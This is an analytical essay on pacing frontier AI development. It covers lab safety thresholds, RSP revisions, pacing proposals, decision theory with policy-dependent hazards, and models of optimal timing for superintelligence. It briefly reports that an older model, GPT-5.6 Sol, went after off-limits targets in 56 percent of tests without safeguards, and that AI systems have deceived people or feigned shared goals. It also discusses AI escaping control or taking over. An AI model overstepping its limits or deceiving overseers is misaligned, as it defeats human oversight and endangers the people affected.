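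On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model that was not involved in the break-in. It paused work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into a working attack. OpenAI also concluded that its new safeguards were good enough for release.

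The threshold led OpenAI to act on a suspicion instead of waiting for proof, delay parts of Astra's development and release for weeks, and tell the public. But smaller-scale work continued under tighter controls, and the company restarted its largest training run on August 28, four days before it announced the rating. It had set the standard for restarting while that run was on hold. A company that doesn't choose its response in advance has to choose when it has the most to lose from delay, and in this case OpenAI's leadership had the final say.

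The break-in also shows how an indicator can fail to reflect a danger. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in training that followed the break-in, not a capability rating. The Critical threshold measures what a model can do, but the break-in also depended on what the models tended to do and how well OpenAI contained them. OpenAI later ran tests with tempting targets that were off limits. Without its usual safeguards, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went after them 56 percent of the time. Astra, which had the more alarming rating, never did, though this may not hold outside test conditions.

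One way to reach the Critical threshold for self-improvement is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to keep this up for several months. Requiring a sustained pace delays detection. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that about three years' worth of progress could accumulate before the threshold is met, which would take about seven months at five times the old pace. The objection applies less to the other way of reaching Critical, a superhuman AI researcher, which OpenAI could identify sooner. The article also criticizes OpenAI for certifying its own results and never defining a "generation". It proposes halting development when an independent body judges that an AI can complete, half the time, tasks that take people two months.

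OpenAI has also removed a threshold. The first version of its framework had a Critical level for persuasion, which a model would reach if it could "convince almost anyone to take action" on a belief against their natural interest (quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*). OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, explaining that the risk did not meet its definition of severe harm and mostly needed society-wide solutions. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company seemed to be changing its approach to persuasion. Five months later Google DeepMind, looking at similar models, made the opposite decision about the same danger and added a critical level for harmful manipulation.

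### Anthropic changes its promise

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, was a strict trigger rule under which the company would pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and does not promise that Anthropic will follow those recommendations if other developers don't. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace.

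Anthropic still promises to delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable model, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and it has to catch up with them. In other cases it would strongly consider a pause but does not promise one. An employee writing personally in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people, but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy.

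The details of the rule have changed as well:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | The ability to replicate autonomously no longer triggers stronger safeguards automatically, only further evaluation |
| October 2024 | Full evaluations are due after at most six months instead of three, and a fixed sixfold safety buffer disappears |
| April 2026 | "Double the rate of progress" now clearly refers to AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity |
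| July 2026 | AI that merely keeps overall progress from slowing does not meet the threshold, however much it contributes |

Each change has a sensible explanation. Researchers had rushed the three-monthly evaluations, and nobody knew how to measure a sixfold buffer reliably. But longer gaps between tests increase D, and giving up a fixed buffer makes W less certain. The April 2026 clarification matters because doubling the rate of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra estimates that their labour would have to speed up four to nine times. Anyone who had read the threshold as a doubling of productivity would have expected it to apply much earlier.

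The July revision is harder to judge. Anthropic reasonably argues that the threshold is meant to detect runaway self-improvement, and that steady progress gives little reason to expect it. But the company made the change shortly before METR found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed an early warning threshold for this danger, and the people who interpret the threshold run a business that would suffer from a pause. Anthropic does publish each change and its reasons. Its policy also requires an outside reviewer to examine the risk report if a model crosses the research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. But the chief executive and a designated safety officer normally make the decision.

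Legislators have built on these frameworks, and GovAI cites California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act as examples. SB 53 lets developers choose the capability thresholds in the safety plans they have to publish and follow. The numerical thresholds in these laws are set in computing power. As enacted, SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" above 10²⁵. A company knows before training whether it will pass such a threshold, so there is almost no detection delay. But computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and a company that passes the threshold takes on duties such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents but does not have to pause.

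### Buying the option to slow down

A promise to slow AI development is of little use if nobody can carry it out. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which eventually had 1,386 signatures. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control. No company or country wants to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing everyone down together do not exist. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools.

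They wanted "the option to buy time" and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The value of an option does not depend on knowing when, or whether, anyone will use it. Suppose the tools cost 2, there is a 20 percent chance that the world will need to slow down, and slowing down would then prevent a loss of 60. Building the tools has an expected net value of 0.2 × 60 − 2 = 10. If slowing down immediately costs 25 and prevents the same loss, it is worthwhile only when the chance is above about 42 percent. At 20 percent, it is better to build the tools and carry on for now.

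Dean Ball, who in 2024 thought it was too early to regulate, had since joined OpenAI and signed the statement. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* collects comments in which Ball said he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Its signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, but most employees did not sign. In an early count, about 10 percent of employees had signed at Anthropic, 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google DeepMind.

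The option's value also depends on the tools being ready in time. If there is only a 50 percent chance of that, their value in the example falls from 10 to 4, and if they are certain to be late, the money is wasted. Ilya Sutskever, the head of Safe Superintelligence, added in his comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that the tools would have to be international and that bad ones could make things worse.

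The statement prepares a response but lacks the indicator, threshold and decision-maker that a trigger rule needs. That probably made it easier to sign. It also postpones the hardest argument, because some people think the trigger has already been met. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that experts put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at anywhere from 2 percent to more than 90 percent. He argued that officials would immediately close a bridge if experts disagreed that much about its safety. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* reaches a similar conclusion by asking what commitments people would have written in 2020. They might have promised to pause if AI deceived people or pretended to share their goals, and AI systems have since done this or come close.

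Nobody can check what people would have promised in 2020, and they might have chosen poor indicators. A model deceiving a researcher in a test is evidence of a problem, but not necessarily one that justifies halting all development. The argument is still a fair warning against leaving rules unwritten, because people can get used to each new sign of danger and decide that the real threshold must be higher.

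### Four ways to pace American companies

About a week after the employees' statement, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* described what the tools might look like in the United States. Pacing here means deliberately moderating how fast AI capabilities advance.

| Option | What companies would have to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Stop improving their best models, for example by using all their computing power to serve customers | Meant only as a stopgap |
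| Computing quotas | Use at least 70 percent of computing power for customers and 25 percent for published safety research | Gains most of its time before AI is very capable, when time is worth less |
| Older models only | Use AI for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months ago | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| Risk cap | Stay below a maximum risk, as judged by outside assessors | Depends on the assessors' judgement |

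The forecasters would start with the simplest option and move towards harder ones, choosing either quotas or the rule about older models. Quotas could work even if auditors cannot tell safety research from research that makes AI more capable. A company that had to publish its results would have little reason to cheat, because it would be paying for advances that it had to share with its competitors.

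The rule about older models needs no separate trigger because it holds research back much more when AI improves quickly. If AI improves slowly, a nine-month-old model is almost as good as a new one, so the rule barely slows research. People who doubt that AI will soon improve itself can therefore support the rule, since they would expect it to have little effect. Anthropic's experiment with waiting 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research is a much milder version of the rule.

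The AI Futures Project thinks a risk cap would be best if it worked well. Companies would have to make a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is low enough, and could move faster when they had a good one. For illustration, the project proposes a limit of about 1 percent existential risk per company per month. Three companies at that limit for 18 months would have a cumulative hazard of 0.54, or a 42 percent chance of catastrophe. If the transition took 30 months, the chance would rise to 59 percent, so a monthly cap alone does not limit the total risk.

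The AI Futures Project does not want to rely on safety cases yet. Competent assessors would need time to prepare, companies would press them for favourable verdicts, and a hostile government could use a subjective standard to punish a company it disliked. Auditors can check a quota more objectively. Anthropic has done the opposite, replacing lists of required safeguards with a demand for strong arguments, because it found fixed lists too rigid. Both worries are reasonable, but while companies judge their own arguments, the AI Futures Project has the better case for starting with something outsiders can count.

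The forecasters are confident that aggressive pacing should begin at about the time of the Automated Coder, the milestone at which companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Their median forecasts for that milestone ranged from 2027 to 2030. Some thought starting immediately would be clearly good, while others thought it would be neutral or only slightly good.

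Waiting for the milestone is risky because the government might change its mind, or because AI might pass more dangerous milestones before everyone agrees that this one has arrived. In one illustration, the forecasters assume 18 months at full speed between the Automated Coder and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. If it took six months to agree that the first milestone had passed and a year to set up risk assessors, there would be no time left. A simple pause might still come in time because the government could impose it with little preparation. The whole team wanted to test moderate pacing immediately, preferably by making companies spend 5 to 20 percent of their computing power on published safety research.

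## When the response changes the risk it responds to

The rules for choosing start dates assumed that the danger arrives at the same time whatever people do. A government that slows AI development is trying to change when it arrives. The hazard is then endogenous, meaning it depends on the actions being considered, and officials cannot compare those actions using a single forecast. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, complained that most research on AI timelines treated the arrival of superintelligence as "a fixed and inevitable moment in the future". Far fewer people had asked which arrival date would be best.

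### One forecast for each act

The earlier formula for expected loss used the same forecast, P(t), for every act. If acts can change the danger, each needs its own forecast, Pₐ(t), which is the distribution of arrival dates if people carry out act a. It also helps to divide the loss into two parts. Let qₐ(t) be the chance that arrival at date t leads to a catastrophe, and D(a, t) the damage if it does. Then

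expected loss(a) = C(a) + Σ Pₐ(t) × qₐ(t) × D(a, t)

A response can reduce this total in three ways. Stockpiling food and spare parts for the power grid reduces the damage, D. Limiting the computing power companies use for training moves the date, which changes P. Better methods for making AI systems behave as intended reduce q, the chance of harm at arrival. A slowdown may change both P and q if researchers use the extra time to make the systems safer.

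A limit on computing power might delay the catastrophe without making it less likely to happen eventually. The extra years would be worth having, but worth much less than avoiding the catastrophe.

### Why a table can point to the wrong act

One act dominates another if it has the better outcome in every column of the decision table. The dominant act then seems to be the right choice whatever the probabilities are, so the decision maker appears not to need a forecast at all. Richard Jeffrey, who had argued that scientists should report probabilities, explained in *The Logic of Decision* (1965) why this can go wrong. His example was a country deciding whether to give up its nuclear weapons. With invented losses, the table might look like this:

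| Act | War | Peace |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the weapons | 100 (destruction) | 10 (the status quo) |
| Disarm | 60 (foreign rule) | 0 (a better peace) |

Disarming has the lower loss whether or not war comes, but it may also make war more likely. If the chance of war is 10 percent with the weapons and 80 percent without them, keeping them has an expected loss of 19 and disarming has one of 48. Someone who thinks the weapons themselves provoke war would use different probabilities and could reach the opposite conclusion. Dominance reasoning can't settle this disagreement because it leaves out how disarming changes the chance of war.

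The same reasoning can mislead people about slowing AI. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 and slowing down would cause a loss of 5.

| Act | Catastrophe | No catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 100 | 0 |
| Slow down | 105 | 5 |

Slowing down is worse by 5 in both columns, so if the same chance of catastrophe applied to both rows, no forecast could justify it. But if slowing down cuts the chance of catastrophe from 50 to 30 percent, its expected loss is 0.3 × 105 + 0.7 × 5 = 35, compared with 50 for carrying on.

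In this example, slowing down is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than 5 percentage points, whatever the initial risk. Someone who thinks slowing down would cut the risk from 10 to 3 percent should support it, while someone who thinks it would cut the risk from 90 to 88 percent should not.

These have to be causal probabilities, which describe what slowing down would bring about. Ordinary conditional probabilities describe how often catastrophes and slowdowns go together, and they can point the other way. Suppose that AI is equally likely to be of a dangerous kind or a mild kind:

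| Kind of AI | Chance of catastrophe if people carry on | Chance if they slow down | How often governments slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 80% | 50% | 90% |
| Mild | 20% | 10% | 10% |

Slowing down reduces the risk for both kinds, from 50 to 30 percent on average. But governments mostly slow down when AI is dangerous, so catastrophe follows 46 percent of slowdowns and only 26 percent of decisions to carry on. If an official asked forecasters "If governments slow down, how likely is a catastrophe?", they could correctly answer 46 percent, and the official could wrongly conclude that slowing down increases the risk. It would be better to ask how likely a catastrophe is if governments slow down for reasons unrelated to the danger.

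Jeffrey's theory used conditional probabilities. In 1978, Allan Gibbard and William Harper defended using causal probabilities instead, and philosophers still argue about some unusual cases. Choosing an AI policy isn't one of those cases, because officials want to know what effects the policy would have.

### Catastrophes that planners can make more or less likely

Environmental economists have studied endogenous hazards since the 1970s. In *Regulating Activities with Catastrophic Environmental Effects* (1976), Maureen Cropper considered pollution that causes a disaster once it passes an unknown critical level. The planner decides how much pollution to allow, so the probability of disaster depends on the plan and can't be a fixed input to it.

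Harry Clarke and William Reed studied a different case in 1994, in which the hazard rate depends on how much pollution has built up. The planner has a reason to consume more now because a future that might be cut short counts for less, as it would with a higher discount rate. But consuming less would reduce pollution and so lower the hazard rate. Which effect is stronger depends largely on how steeply the hazard rate rises with pollution.

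If the planner wrongly treats the hazard as exogenous, only the first reason remains. The planner may then respond to a higher hazard by polluting more, which raises the hazard further. AI companies could make a similar mistake if they hurried because they thought disaster was coming anyway.

Yacov Tsur and Amos Zemel applied the idea of an unknown critical level to global warming in *Accounting for Global Warming Risks* (1996). In this kind of model, if greenhouse gases have reached a level without setting off the disaster, staying there is safe and only a further rise is risky. The best plan can therefore be to stay put at any of a range of levels, because going higher is not worth the risk and going lower would not make anyone safer.

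### State hazard and step hazard

The danger Clarke and Reed describe grows with every year spent at a given level, so it is a state hazard. The danger in Tsur and Zemel's model comes only from moving to a new level, so it is a step hazard. AI probably involves both. If existing models help criminals attack hospitals, every extra month brings another chance of disaster. But if the first superintelligent system would escape its developers' control within days, the danger is the same whether they took one year or three to build it, unless they learned something useful in the meantime.

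Let Tₖ be the number of years that AI spends at capability level k, sₖ the state hazard per year at that level, and jₖ the step hazard of reaching it. Then

cumulative hazard = Σ (sₖ × Tₖ + jₖ)

Slowing down increases Tₖ but does not by itself change jₖ. Suppose AI has ten more levels to pass through, each with a state hazard of 0.005 a year and a step hazard of 0.03.

| Pace | Total state hazard | Total step hazard | Chance of catastrophe |
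|---|---|---|---|
| One level a year | 0.05 | 0.30 | 30% |
| One level every two years | 0.10 | 0.30 | 33% |
| One level every two years, with each step a third safer | 0.10 | 0.20 | 26% |

Halving the pace raises the risk by three percentage points if nobody uses the extra year to improve safety, but lowers it by four if that year makes each step a third safer. Supporters of a slowdown therefore need a reason to expect safety research to continue and succeed.

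McAleese used this distinction to estimate the effect of delaying superintelligence by a year. He guessed that a superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something similarly permanent. He also guessed that researchers would need about 50 years to solve the problem, so each year of delay would lower the risk by about one percentage point. For the other dangers, he used estimates from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* of about 0.0001 percentage points a year for natural disasters such as asteroid strikes, and about 0.001 each for nuclear war and climate change.

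Other new technologies are a stronger reason to hurry, since a well-behaved superintelligence might help people survive them. Ord put the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 over the century. Spread evenly, that is about 0.03 percentage points a year, still only a thirtieth of the one-point reduction in risk that McAleese thought a year of safety research would bring. McAleese's estimate is the weakest part of the comparison, because nobody has measured how fast such research reduces the risk. The calculation also leaves out the state hazard of AI itself, which has grown since 2022 as companies have built models that can break into well-protected software.

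### What a month's delay is worth

The same reasoning gives a rule for a short delay. Let H be the step hazard still to come, g the fraction of it that a month of safety work removes, and s the state hazard during that month. Without the delay, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−H). With it, the chance is e^(−s − (1 − g)H). The month therefore reduces the cumulative hazard by

g × H − s

This is the protection that people gain against the later danger, minus their exposure while they wait.

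Suppose H is 0.5, which means a 39 percent chance of catastrophe. If a month of work removes 2 percent of H and the state hazard is 0.002 a month, a month's delay subtracts 0.010 from H and adds 0.002. The chance of avoiding catastrophe rises by about half a percentage point. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100, the delay reduces the expected loss by about 0.5, and it is worthwhile if its other harms, such as later cures and lost income, are smaller than that.

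Each later month of waiting reduces the danger by less because there is less left to remove. In the example, H falls to 0.1 after about 80 months. Another month then removes 0.002 of risk but adds the same amount through exposure, so even someone who ignored every other drawback of waiting should stop. A model that Binder published in 2021 has the same rule in another form, in which the best time to go ahead is when the proportional growth rate of the chance of success has fallen to the background hazard rate.

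The value of a delay depends on how people use the time as well as how long it lasts. If a pause also stops safety researchers from running experiments, g may be close to zero. If a company has already trained a very capable model and thieves might copy it, s is higher than it would have been a year earlier. But researchers can learn more about a dangerous system once they can study it directly, which raises g. A month's delay could therefore help a lot at one stage of development and do harm at another.

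### The argument that faster growth is safer

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that faster technological progress usually makes long-term survival more likely, even if it is more dangerous in the short run. Leopold Aschenbrenner, the second author, also wanted the United States to win the race to AGI.

Their first model contains only state hazard. The hazard rate, δ, depends on the level of technology, A, and on nothing else. If v(A) is the speed at which the world passes through level A, then

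cumulative hazard = ∫ δ(A) / v(A) dA

Passing through a dangerous level twice as fast halves the hazard that people face there. Stopping altogether is the worst plan, because the hazard rate then stays above zero forever and catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine sending the world back to 1924. Life might be safer for a while, but people would have to get through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and with enough repeats one would end in catastrophe.

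This gives no reason to think that the future will ever become safe. If it never does, catastrophe comes sooner or later, and a brief burst of speed makes no difference. Their second model supplies a reason. A planner can give up some consumption to lower the hazard rate, for instance by banning a risky product or paying for pandemic monitoring. A poor society gives up nothing, so the hazard rises as technology improves. In a richer society, extra consumption matters less and the future is worth more, so people spend more on safety and the hazard eventually falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern that economists have proposed for pollution. In the model, people have a chance of surviving for ever only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough that each doubling of consumption adds less wellbeing than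 the last.

In their numerical example, the hazard rate today is 0.1 percent a year and starts to fall after about 25 years. Humanity's chance of long-term survival is about 65 percent. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.011 and raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

That is a small gain for such a large change. By the same figures, halting all technology at today's level for ten years would add only about 0.01 to the cumulative hazard. If the halt reduced the step hazard of AI by more than that, roughly one percentage point, people would be safer overall. The halt would still be a terrible policy because the world would lose ten years of growth, but slowing only AI would sacrifice much less growth.

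Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider step hazard. Suppose doubling the pace multiplies the hazard rate by 2^ζ. If ζ is 1, the hazard rate doubles but applies for half as long, so the total risk stays the same. If rushing makes accidents so much more likely that ζ is 2, the hazard rate quadruples and the total risk doubles. A planner who responds well can change this result, because faster progress may justify stricter safety measures, and one measure can sometimes cover many experiments. For example, monitoring wastewater for new diseases works however many laboratories are active, but each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that their formula exaggerates how often safety measures can be shared.

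Their argument assumes that everything speeds up together, and this is the largest gap between it and the case for racing to build AI. They give a counterexample in which dangerous technology speeds up but safety measures do not. The hazard rate is A multiplied by (1 + t)^(−2), where A is the level of dangerous technology and the second factor represents safety measures that improve on their own schedule. If A grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the cumulative hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is 14 percent. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

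AI seems closer to this counterexample than to a balanced acceleration. A company can double its computing power much faster than a legislature can train auditors. AI might speed up safety research as well, but someone has to direct it to that work. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their argument does not count against regulating risky technologies, and that bad enough policy could overturn it. Their paper is a good reason not to want economic growth in general to stop, but a much weaker reason to build superintelligence sooner.

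### Bostrom's risky operation

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) argues that even a high risk of catastrophe from AI may be worth accepting, which surprised many readers because the philosopher Nick Bostrom had done much to draw attention to the danger of extinction from AI. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who will eventually die without an operation, though the operation could kill the patient at once. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them.

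Bostrom counts only the interests of people who are alive now. He assumes that they have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, which is how long people would live on average if everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone, launching it immediately increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

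This holds for any x below about 97 percent. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit is 33 percent.

Nobody has to choose between launching now and never, so Bostrom then asks how long to wait. He assumes that the chance of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls at a steady rate r as safety research advances. While people wait, they die at a rate m₀ of 1/40, or 2.5 percent, a year. After a successful launch, the rate falls to m₁, which is 1/1,400. The wait that gives the longest life expectancy is

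t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Some of the results are:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

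When the risk is high, waits are longest when research progresses at a slow or moderate pace, because very fast research is soon finished and very slow research makes waiting gain too little to make up for the people who die in the meantime.

A later version of the model divides the wait into the time before AGI is possible and a pause between building it and launching it. Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest just after AGI is built, because researchers can then test the real system. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and would be 20 percent likely to cause a catastrophe if launched today. The risk falls by 5 percent a year until AGI exists, then at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months and 25 percent a year for the next twelve months. If people could choose the pace freely, the best policy, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", would be to build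 AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years before launching it.

### Who counts, and other objections

Bostrom's formula is close to the rule for a month's delay, but it counts a different loss from waiting. He counts all ordinary deaths, at 2.5 percent a year, while someone who cares only about humanity's survival would count the chance of a catastrophe during the wait. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, Bostrom's best wait is 9.4 years, and superintelligence would then still have about a 19 percent chance of killing everyone. With a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the figure in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, a person who cared only about survival would wait about 38 years, until the risk was below 1 percent. Both have the same forecast of how safety research will progress, but they choose different waits because they count different losses.

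The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects to leaving future generations out. He also doubts that most living people share the preferences in the model. He expects that most would reject even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

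Readers made similar objections when Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for discussion. One argued that the choice of ethical view determines the answer. Bostrom replied that working out what each view implies is useful, and that governments behave more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. His reply is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it does not make the result a guide for a government whose citizens care whether humanity continues after them. Bostrom himself writes that his analysis does not support any particular policy on its own.

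The results also depend more on the model's assumptions than the slogan suggests. For a risk of 50 percent that falls by 1 percent a year, the best plan in the basic model is to launch immediately. If people discount future years at 3 percent, the best wait is 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best plan is again to launch immediately, and if extra years of life lose some of their value as lives get longer, the best wait is 4.4 years. Many other cases hardly change, but this one is close to what pessimists about alignment believe.

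Growiec and Prettner (2026) start from different assumptions about wellbeing and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, they ask how much extinction risk a planner should accept in exchange for the wealth that AI could create. At realistic levels of risk aversion, the planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk, and might give up transformative AI altogether if the risk could not be cut to zero. This changes only if wellbeing can grow without limit as people get richer. In Bostrom's basic model, by contrast, a life of 1,400 years is worth 35 times as much as one of 40. Whether an enormous gain can outweigh a large chance of losing everything depends heavily on such assumptions, and a better forecast of the arrival date would not help choose between them.

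Bostrom's model also assumes that people can simply set the launch date. He lists many ways a real pause could go wrong. Work might move to military projects or less careful countries, or a temporary ban might become permanent. Each of these would change q as well as the date, so an official would have to forecast the results of a particular pause, with its exemptions and means of enforcement.

### Does a forecast for each policy restore the split?

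When the date depends on the policy, forecasters can make a separate forecast for each policy. Decision makers then add their own losses and costs, as before. This is the usual reply to the objection that nobody can forecast such a date before choosing a policy.

There is also a way to meet Savage's requirement that acts must not affect the columns of the table. Each column can describe what would happen under both policies, just as the smoker in the earlier example could list the ways her body might react to smoke. In the case where slowing down cuts the risk from 50 to 30 percent, the new table might be:

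| | Catastrophe either way | Only if people carry on | Only if they slow down | No catastrophe either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 28% | 22% | 2% | 48% |
| Loss from carrying on | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss from slowing down | 105 | 5 | 105 | 5 |

Slowing down no longer looks worse in every column, and the expected losses are still 50 for carrying on and 35 for slowing down. Forecasters need only the two totals, 50 percent for carrying on and 30 percent for slowing down, rather than all four probabilities, which would be very hard to estimate.

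This answers the claim that beliefs and values cannot be kept apart, because a supporter and an opponent of a slowdown could accept the same two totals and still disagree about how much a year of delayed medical research matters. But forecasts are harder to separate from choices of response for AI than for the weather. An AI forecaster has to know in some detail which policies are under consideration, whereas a weather forecaster can ignore what people do with umbrellas. "Slow down" is too vague, because a six-month pause by three companies and a ten-year treaty would have different effects. The forecast also has to cover the whole plan, including what people do when the pause ends.

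Forecasts for each policy are also harder to check. If a government slows AI down and no catastrophe follows, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so the 50 percent forecast for carrying on will never be tested. This makes it easier for people to let their preferences influence their estimates, since a supporter of a slowdown can claim a large effect without much fear of being proved wrong. Forecasters can reduce the problem by also predicting things they can observe under the chosen policy, such as how much computing power companies use or how many safety tests their models pass.

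## Estimating how far a slowdown moves the date and the danger

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced slowdown measures specific enough for forecasters to estimate their effects. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build and govern AI, and rejects the idea that building it carries "some fixed, random probability of disaster". If he is right, the hazard is endogenous, and the case for his measures depends on how much they would change it.

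Anthropic adopted two measures at once. It postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives the dates as November to January. Anthropic also will not use any model that advances the frontier for research to make future models more capable until 14 days after training it. Amodei called this wait an experiment. He also wants a law requiring every frontier company to wait, for perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, with an agency able to lengthen the period.

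In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing was meant to give risk prevention time to keep up with capabilities. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. To judge pacing measures by that standard, a forecaster has to estimate how much time they would gain and how much safer that time would make people.

### From a policy to a new date

The AI Futures Project estimates how far a slowdown moves the date by simulating AI research. In the simulation, researchers' labour and computing power produce better AI, which speeds up the research. To assess a policy, the forecasters change the input it affects and see how much later each milestone arrives. A waiting period affects the age of the models that researchers may use, and a limit on research computing affects the share of computing power that goes to research.

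Lifland published the results the day after Amodei's announcement. In the model, the six-week pretraining delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thought this was a slight underestimate. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout the takeoff (the period in which AI automates first its own research and then most other work), the wait would delay a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) by about two weeks and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything (TED-AI) by about four weeks. The proposed legal wait would delay SAR by about two months and TED-AI by 3.5 to 5 months.

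Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same model for a later milestone, superintelligence. They found that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. These figures fit Lifland's well, but they are weak confirmation because any mistake in the shared model would affect both.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a much larger intervention, which would limit the share of its computing power that a company may spend on making AI more capable. In their example of a company today, that share is 64 percent. They roughly estimate that capping it at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

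| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | SAR | 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | TED-AI | 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60 to 90 day wait | SAR | 2 months | Lifland |
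| 60 to 90 day wait | TED-AI | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 15 percent cap on research computing | Intelligence explosion | 1 year | Larsen and Dean |

Only the cap reaches the lower end of Amodei's "year or two", and Larsen and Dean think even a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

A decision maker can account for a delay by moving the old forecast later by the length of the delay. Suppose SAR has a 6 percent chance of arriving in each of the last few months of 2027. A two-month delay takes 12 percentage points off the chance that it arrives by the end of the year, and a delay of two and a half days takes off half a point. This shortcut assumes the delay is the same in every scenario, which is not quite right for a waiting period, because a wait has more effect when AI is improving quickly.

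### Why a two-month wait is not a two-month delay

During a waiting period, researchers keep working with the best model that has already finished its wait. The delay depends on how much worse that model is than the one still waiting.

Suppose the delay builds up over the three stages of a takeoff, with a two-month wait slowing research by 5 percent in the first stage, 20 percent in the second and 40 percent in the third.

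| Stage | Length without a wait | Research speed with older models | Length with the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 12 months | 95% | 12.6 months |
| Middle | 4 months | 80% | 5.0 months |
| Late | 2 months | 60% | 3.3 months |

The wait delays the end of the middle stage by about 1.6 months and the end of the takeoff by almost three months. So the same rule can delay one milestone by less than the length of the wait and a later one by more. Lifland's estimates have this pattern, with a longer delay for TED-AI than for SAR.

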